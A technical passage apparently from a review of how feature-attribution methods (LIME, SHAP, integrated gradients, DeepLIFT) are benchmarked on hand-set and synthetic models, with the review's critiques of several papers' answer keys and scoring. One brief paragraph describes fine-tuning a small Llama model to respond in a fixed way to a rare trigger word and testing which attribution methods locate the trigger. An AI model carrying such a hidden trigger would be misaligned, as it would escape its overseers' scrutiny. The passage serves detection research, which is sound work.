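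They proved that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of copies grows, provided the function is bounded and the regression has no penalty. For an additive function, LIME splits the explanation coordinate by coordinate. The coefficient of feature j depends only on the term gⱼ, and an unused feature gets zero. This works because LIME draws each feature independently, so the other features average out. Their formula then simplifies to

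βⱼ = (average of gⱼ in the input's bin) − (average of gⱼ over the other bins)

LIME therefore passes the decoy test, apart from noise due to the limited number of copies. But βⱼ is not the feature's contribution relative to a reference value. Take f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ again, with data spread evenly between −1 and 1:

| Input | Correct, zero reference | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
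| (1, −1, 0.5) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (0.7, −0.7, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.7, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1, 0) | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The first row matches by chance. In the second, the inputs have changed but remain in the same bins, so the attribution stays the same. In the third, both features fall in the middle bin of five, and the other four bins average to the same value, so LIME assigns zero attribution to features that the model uses. Garreau and von Luxburg, who do not consider this property desirable, demonstrated it on a linear model with ten features, where going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

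On a linear function, how fast the weights fall does not affect βⱼ. The penalty matters only if it is large compared with the total weight of the copies. With 5,000 copies, the default penalty of 1 made no visible difference, while a penalty of 1,000 shrank the coefficients.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a different version of LIME, which fits a penalised regression to 200 perturbed copies of the input, weighted by a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1. With the usual form of that kernel, a copy at distance 1 from the input has a weight of e⁻⁵⁰, practically zero. Unless many copies land very close to the input, even a small penalty could shrink the attribution towards zero. Running this version on a linear network would be a quick way to check.

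### Linear regression passes, logistic regression fails

Rahnama et al. (2023), in *Can Local Explanation Techniques Explain Linear Additive Models?*, trained three kinds of model on 40 public datasets, 20 for regression and 20 for classification. For linear regression, they took wⱼxⱼ, the weight times the value, as the true score of feature j. For the two classifiers, logistic regression and Gaussian naive Bayes, they used the *log odds*, log(p/(1 − p)) for a predicted probability p. In logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Gaussian naive Bayes describes each feature by a separate bell curve in each class, and its log odds are a sum of one term per feature.

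They ran LIME and KernelSHAP with 5,000 samples each. They also ran *local permutation importance* (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with the values from other rows and averages the change in output. They graded each explainer by Spearman's rank correlation between the sizes of its attributions and the sizes of the true scores, ignoring signs. The correlation is 1 if both rank the features in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. They expected an accurate explainer to average above 0.7.

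| Model | LIME | KernelSHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

Rahnama et al. concluded that LIME and KernelSHAP explain linear regression accurately but can't be trusted for high-stakes classification. The mathematics doesn't support this contrast. The researchers gave the explainers the log odds of the logistic regression, not the probabilities. Those log odds are a linear function of the inputs, as is the output of a linear regression, so a black-box explainer can't distinguish the two models.

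The paper suggests two reasons for the failure. One is that the explainers fit straight lines to probabilities, but this task had no probabilities. The other is that the classifiers have more complex decision boundaries, but a logistic regression has a flat boundary.

Differences in output scale matter because a model that is additive in its log odds is not additive in its probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* applies LIME and KernelSHAP to probabilities and compares them with its own method, which is based on log odds. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares KernelSHAP with additive models whose terms it reads off directly, and for classification it reports contributions on the log-odds scale.

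### Categories and the position of zero

Categorical features, such as occupation or marital status, are a better explanation for the low scores. Six of the 20 classification datasets have no such features, and on those six the logistic regression scores average 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for KernelSHAP. On the other 14, both average about 0.01. When Rahnama et al. turned numerical features into categorical ones in artificial data, the scores for linear regression also fell.

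They coded each category as a separate column that holds 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has weights of 1, 3 and 5 for categories A, B and C, which cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. For a person in category A, the true scores are (1, 0, 0), because weight times value is zero for every category that doesn't apply. SHAP measures from the average and gives

(1 · 0.5, −3 · 0.3, −5 · 0.2) = (0.5, −0.9, −1)

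This is correct for SHAP, since not being in category C lowers the output compared with the average person. But the order by size is almost the opposite of the true scores, with a rank correlation of −0.87. LIME gives (1, −3, −5) if it compares each column's actual value with the alternative, and also scores −0.87. A dataset with many such columns could easily pull the average down to zero even if the explainers made no errors.

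Preprocessing also affects where zero falls. Standardising a numerical feature puts zero at its mean, while min-max scaling puts it at the feature's minimum. This changes wⱼxⱼ but not SHAP's wⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which stays the same when the inputs are shifted or rescaled. On logistic regression, LIME scored higher than KernelSHAP with standardised data (0.258 to 0.212) but lower with min-max scaling (0.165 to 0.239), although the models' test accuracy hardly changed.

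For naive Bayes, even the true score is partly arbitrary. Take a feature with mean 0 in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. Its term in the log odds is

g(x) = ln 3 − (4/9)x²

At x = 0 the true score in this benchmark is ln 3, or 1.10. With a zero reference, ablation and the Shapley value give 0, because the feature is at its reference. SHAP gives 2.22 if the two classes are equally common. Moving ln 3 into the model's overall constant would change the true score to 0 without changing any prediction. A reference value removes this ambiguity, because constants cancel in g(x) − g(r).

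Tan and colleagues mention a related problem with correlated terms. If two features are always equal in the data, then x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ give the same predictions, so the data cannot determine which is right. When the weights are known, attributions to the model don't have this ambiguity.

### Two methods that should have matched

The results for LPI are harder to explain. On an additive function, replacing feature j with values from other rows changes only that feature's term, so LPI gives E[gⱼ(Xⱼ)] − gⱼ(xⱼ). This is the SHAP value with its sign reversed. The benchmark ignored signs, so LPI and KernelSHAP should have had the same score on all three kinds of model if they used the same rows.

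For the linear regression on the Quakes dataset, which has three features, KernelSHAP scored 0.845 and LPI scored −0.105. With standardised features, both should have been close to 1. Either the two methods used very different data to fill in absent features, or there was an error in the code. The paper's comparison of additive explanations with LPI, which it classes as non-additive, therefore provides little evidence about additivity.

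Sampling can't explain all the low scores either. The Haberman dataset also has three numerical features, so KernelSHAP has only eight sets of features to evaluate, but it scored 0.461 on the logistic regression. On two other datasets, the scores of LIME and KernelSHAP fell sharply when the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 7,000. The paper suggests that more samples may widen the neighbourhood around the input. But in the default LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed, the number of samples doesn't affect where they fall.

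### Ranks, angles and distances

Which explainer scored best also depended on the similarity measure. On logistic regression, LIME did best by rank correlation, LPI by cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists) and KernelSHAP by Euclidean similarity (which compares them number by number). In an earlier version, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) found LPI best by rank correlation and LIME best by the other two measures.

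The 2023 paper illustrates the point with a true score of (0.32, 0.2, 0.42) and two candidate explanations, (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). The first candidate scores better on rank correlation, as the paper states. It also scores better on cosine similarity (0.99 against 0.82) and Euclidean distance, although the paper states that the second does better on both.

The measures conflict if the true scores are (3, 1, 0.9). The explanation (3, 0.9, 1) is nearly perfect, but it swaps the order of the two small features, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.5. The explanation (1.2, 1.1, 1) has a rank correlation of 1 even though it gives the first feature less than half its credit. Decoys make ranks even less reliable, because their true scores are all zero and tiny rounding errors decide their order.

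*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes testing the measures by degrading an explanation by a known amount and checking which measures detect the change. It also turns every explanation into a predictor by the same procedure, so differences in how the contributions are combined don't affect the comparison.

### Matching terms in 2,000 synthetic models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, compared the actual contributions instead of their ranks. They generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, of which up to 95% were decoys. Some formulas contained interactions between two or three features. The inputs were independent and uniform between −1 and 1.

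Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they tested three other explainers:

- MAPLE uses decision trees to find training cases similar to the input and fits a linear model to them.
- Partial dependence fixes one feature at its actual value and averages the output over the data for all the others.
- SHAPR estimates the conditional version of the Shapley value.

The output of an explainer that returns one number per feature can't be compared directly with a formula such as x₁ + x₂x₃. The *MatchEffects* algorithm solves this by linking each term of the model to every attribution that shares a feature with it, then comparing the total of the terms in each linked group with the total of the attributions. Here, it compares the attribution of x₁ with the term x₁, and the sum of the attributions of x₂ and x₃ with the term x₂x₃.

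If one term involved every feature, there would be a single group, and any explainer that satisfied completeness would pass. They therefore also report how closely the groups match, by dividing the number of features a term and an attribution share by the number that appear in either. The average is 1 when every feature has its own term, and 0.75 for x₁ + x₂x₃.

Error grew for all explainers with more features, more interactions and larger interactions, and SHAP did best. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. LIME often failed because the formula was undefined for its altered copies of the input, for example when they put a negative number inside a logarithm. Its average error seemed to fall with more features because it had managed only the simpler of the large formulas.

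SHAP's growing error must come from estimation or from the comparison, not from Shapley values misrepresenting these interactions. MatchEffects puts interacting features in one group, and the exact marginal Shapley values of a group always add up to the group's contribution minus its average contribution. After the correction for averages described below, exact values would therefore have had zero error on every formula. Sampling is a likely cause, since KernelSHAP's sampling error appears only when features interact.

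### Correcting for scale and mean

Carmichael and Scheirer criticise earlier tests for comparing LIME and SHAP directly with a model's weights. They turned off LIME's binning, but LIME still standardises the data before fitting, so for a linear model with weight wᵢ it returns wᵢσᵢ, where σᵢ is the feature's standard deviation. They divided each coefficient by σᵢ and multiplied it by the feature's value xᵢ to get a contribution. SHAP's values are already contributions, but they are measured from the mean, so Carmichael and Scheirer added back the average of each true contribution.

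One example of the effect is f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃ at (1, −1, 0.5), where the inputs have means of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 1. The true contributions are (2, 1, 0). Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so it is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular.

| Explainer and treatment | Result | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
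| LIME, as returned | (1, −2, 0) | 1.00 |
| LIME, multiplied by the input only | (1, 2, 0) | 0.20 |
| LIME, rescaled and multiplied | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| SHAP, as returned | (0.4, 1.5, 0) | 0.34 |
| SHAP, with the averages added back | (2, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Partial dependence, as returned | (1.5, 2.6, 1.1) | 0.22 |

Every explainer here works perfectly, but without the corrections LIME gets the score of an unrelated list.

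Partial dependence also needs a correction. On an additive model, it equals the SHAP value plus the model's average output (1.1 here), so even the decoy appears to contribute 1.1. Carmichael and Scheirer used the partial dependence curve as the contribution and described no correction.

### Results on real data

They also trained additive models on real datasets. One type was a *generalised additive model* (GAM), which fits a smooth curve to each feature and may include some interaction terms. The other was a network made of separate small networks whose outputs are added together. The datasets covered Boston house prices, COMPAS, credit applications from the company FICO, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are the average cosine distances:

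| Dataset and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
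| MNIST, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAPR could not handle categorical features. The explainers' errors can hide a network's use of racial data. One feature in the Boston data is based on the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP recovered the network's use of this feature with a small error, LIME found only its average contribution, and MAPLE missed it entirely.

SHAP's near-zero errors fit the theory, but the correction also helped by adding back the average true contributions, which gave SHAP part of the answer and wasn't done for the other explainers. For example, if two terms contribute 10 and 5 on average, and 11 and 4 for one input, an explainer that always returned (0, 0) would be corrected to (10, 5), which is only 0.007 from the truth in cosine distance. A fairer comparison would subtract the averages from the true contributions and from every explainer's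 results.

The missing correction probably explains much of the 0.340 for partial dependence. Almost every feature in the Boston model had its own term, and on a purely additive model partial dependence and SHAP differ only by a constant.

LIME and MAPLE output a slope times the feature's value, which equals the contribution only if the term is a straight line through the origin. The curves in a GAM can bend sharply, which may be why both methods did much worse on the GAMs than on the networks.

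Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than SHAP. This is expected on the Boston data, because conditional Shapley values move credit between correlated features. The synthetic inputs were independent, so SHAP and SHAPR should agree on them, and SHAPR's larger errors there must have another cause, such as poor estimates of the conditional distributions.

### Three kinds of failure

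The failures in the two benchmarks fall into three kinds, which two checks can tell apart. In the first kind, the explainer measures a different quantity from the one in the answer key. More samples do not remove this error, but scoring the explainer against the correct answer for the quantity it measures does. In the second kind, the explainer aims for the right quantity but misses it because of sampling or a penalty, so more samples or a smaller penalty reduce the error. If neither check removes the error, the explainer or the test has a real fault.

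| Result | Probable kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME score near zero on data with many categories | Different quantity | Measure the true scores from the same reference |
| LIME gives the same attribution throughout a bin | Different quantity | Compare with the formula for bins |
| SHAPR differs from the additive terms on Boston | Different quantity | Compare with conditional Shapley values |
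| SHAP's error grows with interactions | Sampling | Evaluate more sets of features |
| KernelSHAP scores 0.223 and LIME 0.856 on a logistic regression with 58 features | Possibly a penalty | Switch the L1 penalty off |
| LIME gives no explanation for 61% of the synthetic formulas | Real fault | Keep the copies inside the formula's valid range |
| LPI and KernelSHAP disagree on linear regression | Real fault, or different data | Run both on the same rows |

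The 58-feature case is a guess based on Carmichael and Scheirer's experience. They switched off the penalty because it would have removed far too many features.

The scores apply to the 2023 software and settings, and a newer release with different defaults could change any of them. The checks are quick to repeat on a hand-set linear network. For example, a program that returns wᵢxᵢ on such a network is not computing LIME with its default settings.

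## Breaking one condition at a time

An agreement network can serve as the control in an experiment. For 2x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a zero reference, all four definitions give (2, −1). If a designer adds one term that breaks one condition and reruns the same program, any new disagreement must come from that term.

Under each of the four definitions, adding two functions adds their attributions. The designer can therefore calculate the new term's attributions separately and add them to the control's.

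### Adding an interaction

Take the product x₁x₂ as the new term. At (1, 1) it raises the output from 1 to 2.

| Definition | Control, 2x₁ − x₂ | New term, x₁x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Ablation | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| Shapley value | (2, −1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |

Gradient × input and ablation credit both features with the whole product, so their attributions sum to 3 although the output is only 2.

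A ReLU network can't multiply exactly, but a single unit does the job when the inputs are zeros and ones. Added to the offset design with an output weight of k, it gives

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2) − ReLU(x₂ + 2) + k·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2

Setting k = 0 gives the control. At (1, 1), gradient × input and ablation give (2 + k, −1 + k), and the other two give (2 + k/2, −1 + k/2). At k = 1, ablation gives x₂ an attribution of zero, so x₂ looks like a decoy, although it lowers the output by 1 whenever x₁ is 0. For k between 1 and 2, the attribution to x₂ is positive under ablation and negative under the Shapley value.

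If a program returns the wrong list at k = 0, interactions aren't the cause. If the list is correct, changing k to 1 shows which pair of definitions includes the one the program implements, because the credit for x₁ rises by 1 for one pair and by 0.5 for the other. Distinguishing the definitions within a pair requires a different kind of term.

### Adding a backup

Start with the control y = x₁ and add a unit that takes over when x₁ is missing:

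y = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

This network computes max(x₁, x₂), like an alarm that responds to the stronger of two smoke sensors. At (1, 0.9), the added unit's total is −0.1, so the unit is closed and x₁ sets the output.

| Definition | Control, x₁ | New unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Ablation | (1, 0) | (−0.9, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
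| Shapley value | (1, 0) | (−0.45, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

The unit stays closed along the whole straight line from the reference to the input, so it doesn't affect integrated gradients. Ablating x₁ opens the unit, so the output falls only to 0.9. Ablation therefore attributes only 0.1 to x₁, even though x₁ alone determined the original output. The Shapley value also includes the order in which x₂ is added first and raises the output to 0.9 by itself.

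The definitions also respond very differently to a small change in the input. Swapping the two readings to (0.9, 1) moves all the credit from x₁ to x₂ under gradient × input and integrated gradients, but only changes the Shapley values from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55).

### The XAI-Units results

The XAI-Units benchmark applies the same idea to a set of networks. Lee and colleagues compare its tests to software unit tests, each of which checks one small behaviour. Every hand-set model has a matching data generator, so the model makes no errors on its own data. They used ten input features (twenty in the test of conflicting features) and 1,000 test points, and ran five trials. For comparison, they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on 2,600 points from each generator.

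They ran the Captum versions of seven methods. *Shapley sampling* estimates the Shapley value from random orders of the features. LIME appears twice, once with ordinary linear regression and once with the lasso, which has an L1 penalty. The scores below are mean squared errors, with the hand-set model first and the trained networks second:

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflicting features | Interacting features |
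|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 |
| LIME, linear | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 |
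| LIME, lasso | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.092 / 0.113 | 0.090 / 0.093 |

The weighted sum is the control. Every method passes it except LIME with the lasso, whose penalty pulls the attributions slightly towards zero. The errors in the other two columns therefore come from the added behaviour or from how the benchmark defines the right answer for it.

The scores for trained networks need more careful interpretation because the answer key describes the hand-set model, which a trained network only approximates. On the conflicting features, the trained networks had a prediction error of 0.160, so some of the attribution error comes from the networks rather than the attribution methods.

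### Three methods with one score

On the hand-set models in this table, DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients always tie. The explanation is a property of the networks. According to the library's documentation, XAI-Units' *model*, the code that sets their weights returns no biases. Multiplying every input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number α multiplies its output by α too:

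f(αx) = α · f(x)

The slope is then the same at every point on the line from zero to x, so the average slope equals the slope at x. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero reference give the same attributions on all such networks, and uses this to build a fast attribution method. DeepLIFT also gives the same attributions because, without biases, its ratio for each ReLU equals that ReLU's slope.

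These hand-set models can violate additivity to any degree while the three methods still agree. The methods disagreed on the trained networks, where gradient × input had an error of 0.108 on the conflicting features and integrated gradients had an error of 0.060.

### A feature and the switch that cancels it

In the conflicting-features model, each ordinary feature x has a switch c. The feature adds wx to the output when c = 0 and nothing when c = 1. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose normal temperature would be reassuring if the patient hadn't just taken a fever-reducing drug.

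When the switch is on, the answer key assigns wx to the feature and −wx to the switch. The three gradient-based methods assign zero to both, because the switch turns off the unit that carries the feature. The Shapley value assigns them wx/2 and −wx/2, because half the orders add the feature before the switch. Its error for each input is half that of the gradient methods, so its squared error is a quarter of theirs.

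The size of the scores can also be predicted. By default, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.conflicting* draws inputs from a normal distribution and weights between −1 and 1, and turns on half the switches. If the weights are uniformly distributed and the inputs have variance 1, the average of (wx)² is 1/3. Integrated gradients should score 1/6, or 0.167, and the exact Shapley value 0.042. The reported scores are 0.175 for integrated gradients and 0.055 for Shapley sampling, which is probably slightly high because it uses a limited number of random orders.

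KernelSHAP's score of 0.470 needs another explanation, because it is worse than the score of about 0.25 that a program returning zero for every feature would get under the same assumptions. Sampling too few sets of the twenty features is a more likely cause than the model's nonlinearity, which Lee and colleagues suggest is why methods based on a linear fit struggle. KernelSHAP can find the exact Shapley values of a nonlinear model if it sees enough sets of features. In a small run in XAI-Units' *Quickstart* with three ordinary features and three switches, KernelSHAP scored 0.045 and Shapley sampling 0.031, while DeepLIFT scored 0.142.

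LIME's results also look like noise. The lasso penalty made LIME worse on the weighted sum, but it cut the error on the conflicting features from 0.179 to 0.092. Shrinking the coefficients would reduce the error in this way if the estimates were scattered widely around the right values.

### The order of removal

In the interacting-features model, the switch changes the feature's weight instead of cancelling the feature. Integrated gradients has an error of 0.000 and Shapley sampling 0.073, but which method scores better depends on the answer key.

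Suppose the output is x when c = 0 and 3x when c = 1. At x = 1 and c = 1 the output is 3. It is 1 with the switch reset to zero and 0 with the feature reset, whatever the switch does. The benchmark computes the key by resetting the feature first and the switch second:

- The feature gets 3 − 0 = 3.
- The switch gets 0 − 0 = 0.

In the opposite order, the switch gets 3 − 1 = 2 and the feature gets 1 − 0 = 1. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 2 to the feature and 1 to the switch.

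Integrated gradients matches the benchmark's order because the network has no biases. The slope in x at (1, 1) is 3, and it is the same all the way from zero, so the feature gets 3. That is the entire output, so completeness leaves nothing for the switch. Here are the mean squared errors of both methods against each possible key:

| Answer key | Correct attribution (x, c) | Integrated gradients, (3, 0) | Shapley value, (2, 1) |
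|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reset first | (3, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Switch reset first | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Average of both orders | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |

If the weights are a and b instead of 1 and 3, the switch changes the output by d = (b − a)x. The Shapley value for each member of the pair then differs from the benchmark's answer key by d/2, and more samples cannot reduce this error. In XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features*, the default weights lie between −1 and 1, the switch is off half the time, and every feature belongs to a pair. If the weights are evenly spread and x has mean square 1, exact Shapley values have an expected error of 1/12, or 0.083. The reported error of 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.067 over the five trials, is in line with what a program that computes Shapley values exactly would be expected to get.

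The cancelling switch is the special case b = 0, but for that model Lee and colleagues reset the switch first. Their two tests therefore use opposite conventions for the same kind of network. These are the expected scores of exact methods under both conventions, with the default settings:

| Test | Method | Feature reset first | Switch reset first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting features | Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.333 |
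| Interacting features | Shapley value | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Conflicting features | Integrated gradients | 0 | 0.167 |
| Conflicting features | Shapley value | 0.042 | 0.042 |

The benchmark uses the left column for interacting features and the right column for conflicting ones. If it swapped the conventions, the winner would change in both tests, even with the same models and methods.

Each convention is defensible. For the patient with the fever drug, resetting the switch first reveals an effect that the drug has hidden. For a credit score in which salary counts differently for old and young clients, one may want to know what salary contributes at the client's actual age, which requires resetting salary while keeping age fixed. But a user who picks a method based on these scores should know that the scores measure how well the method matches the chosen question.

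The advantage of integrated gradients also depends on how the network behaves at switch values that never occur in the data. A bias-free network can reproduce the two weights over a bounded range of x if it switches weights as soon as c is slightly above zero. The line to (1, 1) then lies entirely in the region where the weight is 3. The function x + 2xc matches this network's output over that range when c is 0 or 1, but its weight on x grows gradually with c, so integrated gradients gives (2, 1), the same as the Shapley value.

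Trained networks probably blend the two weights in a similarly gradual way. The error of integrated gradients rises from 0.000 to 0.084 on these networks, close to the 0.083 expected of a method that splits the interaction evenly. The error of Shapley sampling barely changes, from 0.073 to 0.074, because the method only evaluates the network on inputs where each feature is either present or reset, and on those inputs the trained networks were close to the hand-set one.

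### The other hand-set tests

Four more models test meaningful zeros, logical AND, logical OR and abrupt changes of slope. The model in the last column has no ground truth, so instead of error, Lee and colleagues measured *maximum sensitivity*, the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly.

| Method | Pertinent negatives | AND | OR | Shattered gradients (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
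| DeepLIFT | 0.000 / 0.351 | 0.000 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.033 | 1.896 / 17.510 |
| Gradient × input | 11.899 / 0.953 | 0.094 / 0.066 | 3.287 / 0.066 | 1.896 / 96.579 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 / 0.345 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 1.896 / 17.943 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 2.089 / 4.652 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.825 / 0.999 |
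| LIME, linear | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.064 / 0.072 | 0.064 / 0.063 | 1.972 / 55.196 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.004 / 0.230 | 0.058 / 0.076 | 0.059 / 0.068 | 2.796 / 2.825 |

A *pertinent negative* is a feature whose value of zero matters. Lee and colleagues' example is a heart rate of zero, which should get a non-zero attribution. However, their answer key uses a zero reference, so it always assigns zero to a feature at zero. The test only scores such a feature when it is 1, where gradient × input fails badly because the slope at 1 is a poor guide to the output at 0. To give a heart rate of zero a non-zero attribution, a designer would have to use a normal heart rate as the reference.

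The OR model computes the maximum of its inputs, like the backup network, and the AND model computes the minimum. Both use 1 for true and −1 for false. The answer key divides the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip to cause it. As printed, the formula has the wrong sign when the output is false, but the zero errors of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients suggest that the code uses the correct sign. If the reference is the flipped input, the key equals the exact Shapley value. Shapley sampling's error of 0.010 is about what 30 random orders per input would produce. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same quantity, has an error 35 times as large.

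Integrated gradients gives the right attributions for these models only because the true inputs all equal exactly 1. If one were 1 and another 0.9, it would assign all the credit to the larger one, as in the backup example.

Gradient × input scores 0.094 on AND and 3.287 on OR. This difference is odd because the two functions are mirror images (the maximum of some numbers is minus the minimum of their negatives), and every other method scores almost the same on both. Either the two networks handle ties differently or one of the scores is wrong. Lee and colleagues say the method does poorly because gradients describe only local behaviour, but that can't explain a difference between mirror images.

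### A bug that training hid

The remaining hand-set test is the classifier that exposed the misplaced normalising step in Captum's version of DeepLIFT. As Shrikumar and colleagues define it, this step takes a feature's contribution to each class and subtracts the mean of its contributions to all the classes. A feature that adds 5 to each of three class scores therefore gets zero for every class. *Not Just a Black Box* gives this as the purpose of the step.

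On the hand-set classifier, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9 (standard deviation 80.5 across the trials), while all the other methods had an error of 0.000. On the trained networks, which reached 94.4% accuracy, the same DeepLIFT code had an error of 0.002, lower than gradient × input and integrated gradients. A tester who used only trained networks would have had no reason to suspect a bug.

XAI-Units also includes trained image and language models. For images, the score is the share of attribution that falls on the shape to be classified. With balanced backgrounds, this share was 94% to 96% for a convolutional network and 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. When the backgrounds were correlated with the classes, it fell to about half for both, as it should if the networks had learned to use the background.

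For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a rare trigger word appears. On the most aggressively tuned version, ablation put 100% of the positive attribution on the trigger word, compared with 67% for Shapley sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. On the milder version, no method got above 8%, although both versions always responded to the trigger. The aggressive tuning also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from about 50% to 8%, so ablation's success there is weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary language models.

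### Counting with a hand-set memory

All the hand-set networks described so far take their whole input at once. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, hand-set the weights of LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time. An LSTM carries a memory, called the cell state, from step to step. Its gates, which take values between 0 and 1, control how much it keeps, adds and outputs.

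The simplest of Hao's networks decides whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s. Its memory is a single counter that goes up by v = tanh(0.5) = 0.46 for each *a* and down by v for each *b*. The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The score for "more *a*s" is the tanh of the final count. Hao expected every symbol to get roughly the same amount of credit, positive for *a* and negative for *b*.

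The counter is additive, but the final tanh is not. Here is what the four definitions give for *aaabb*, where the score is 0.432:

| Definition | Each *a* | Each *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.320 | −0.320 | 0.320 |
| Ablation | 0.432 | −0.296 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.432 | −0.432 | 0.432 |
| Shapley value | 0.391 | −0.370 | 0.432 |

Hao did not test the Shapley value. Of the five methods tested, only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations, and only on this network. Ablation gives each *b* less than each *a* because removing a *b* moves the count further up the tanh, where the curve is flatter. Ablation measures the score correctly, but it doesn't match Hao's expectation because that expectation concerns the counter before the tanh is applied.

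The raw gradient failed on every symbol. Each symbol has two input entries, one for *a* and one for *b*, with equal and opposite slopes. Hao added the two slopes, so every symbol got zero.

In *aabbb*, LRP wrongly assigned relevance only to the last *b*. The counter returns to zero after *aabb*, and LRP passes relevance back through the memory in proportion to what the memory holds, so none reaches the first four symbols. Hao tested this explanation by loosening the gates so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. The test used 1,000 random strings, each with at least one balanced beginning such as *aabb*. At the tightest gate setting, LRP assigned no relevance to at least one balanced beginning in 99.8% of the strings. This fell to 22% at a looser setting, where the network still classified every string correctly. With the gates looser still, it fell to 0.2%, but accuracy dropped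 to 90.1%.

### One task, two memories

Hao also built two networks for the harder task of detecting whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, possibly with other symbols between the two letters. One network counts symbols and completed pairs. The other simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that remembers only which of a few states it is in. Both classify every string correctly.

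On the counting version, the string *aacb* contains a natural backup because either *a* can form the pair with *b*. Removing one *a* therefore changes nothing, and both ablation and gradient × input assign zero to each *a*. Hao expected every symbol that belongs to a pair to receive credit, and integrated gradients did credit the *a*s.

On the automaton version, all five methods failed. Gradient × input, the raw gradient and LRP credited only the last symbol, and integrated gradients showed no clear pattern. Ablation used zeros as the reference value for an absent symbol, but in this network zeros reset the memory to its starting state and erase everything read so far.

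To compare the methods by numbers, Hao repeatedly removed the symbol with the highest score until no pair was left, and recorded how much of the string had gone. Lower is better:

| Method | Counting version | Automaton version |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Ablation | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
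| Raw gradient | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |

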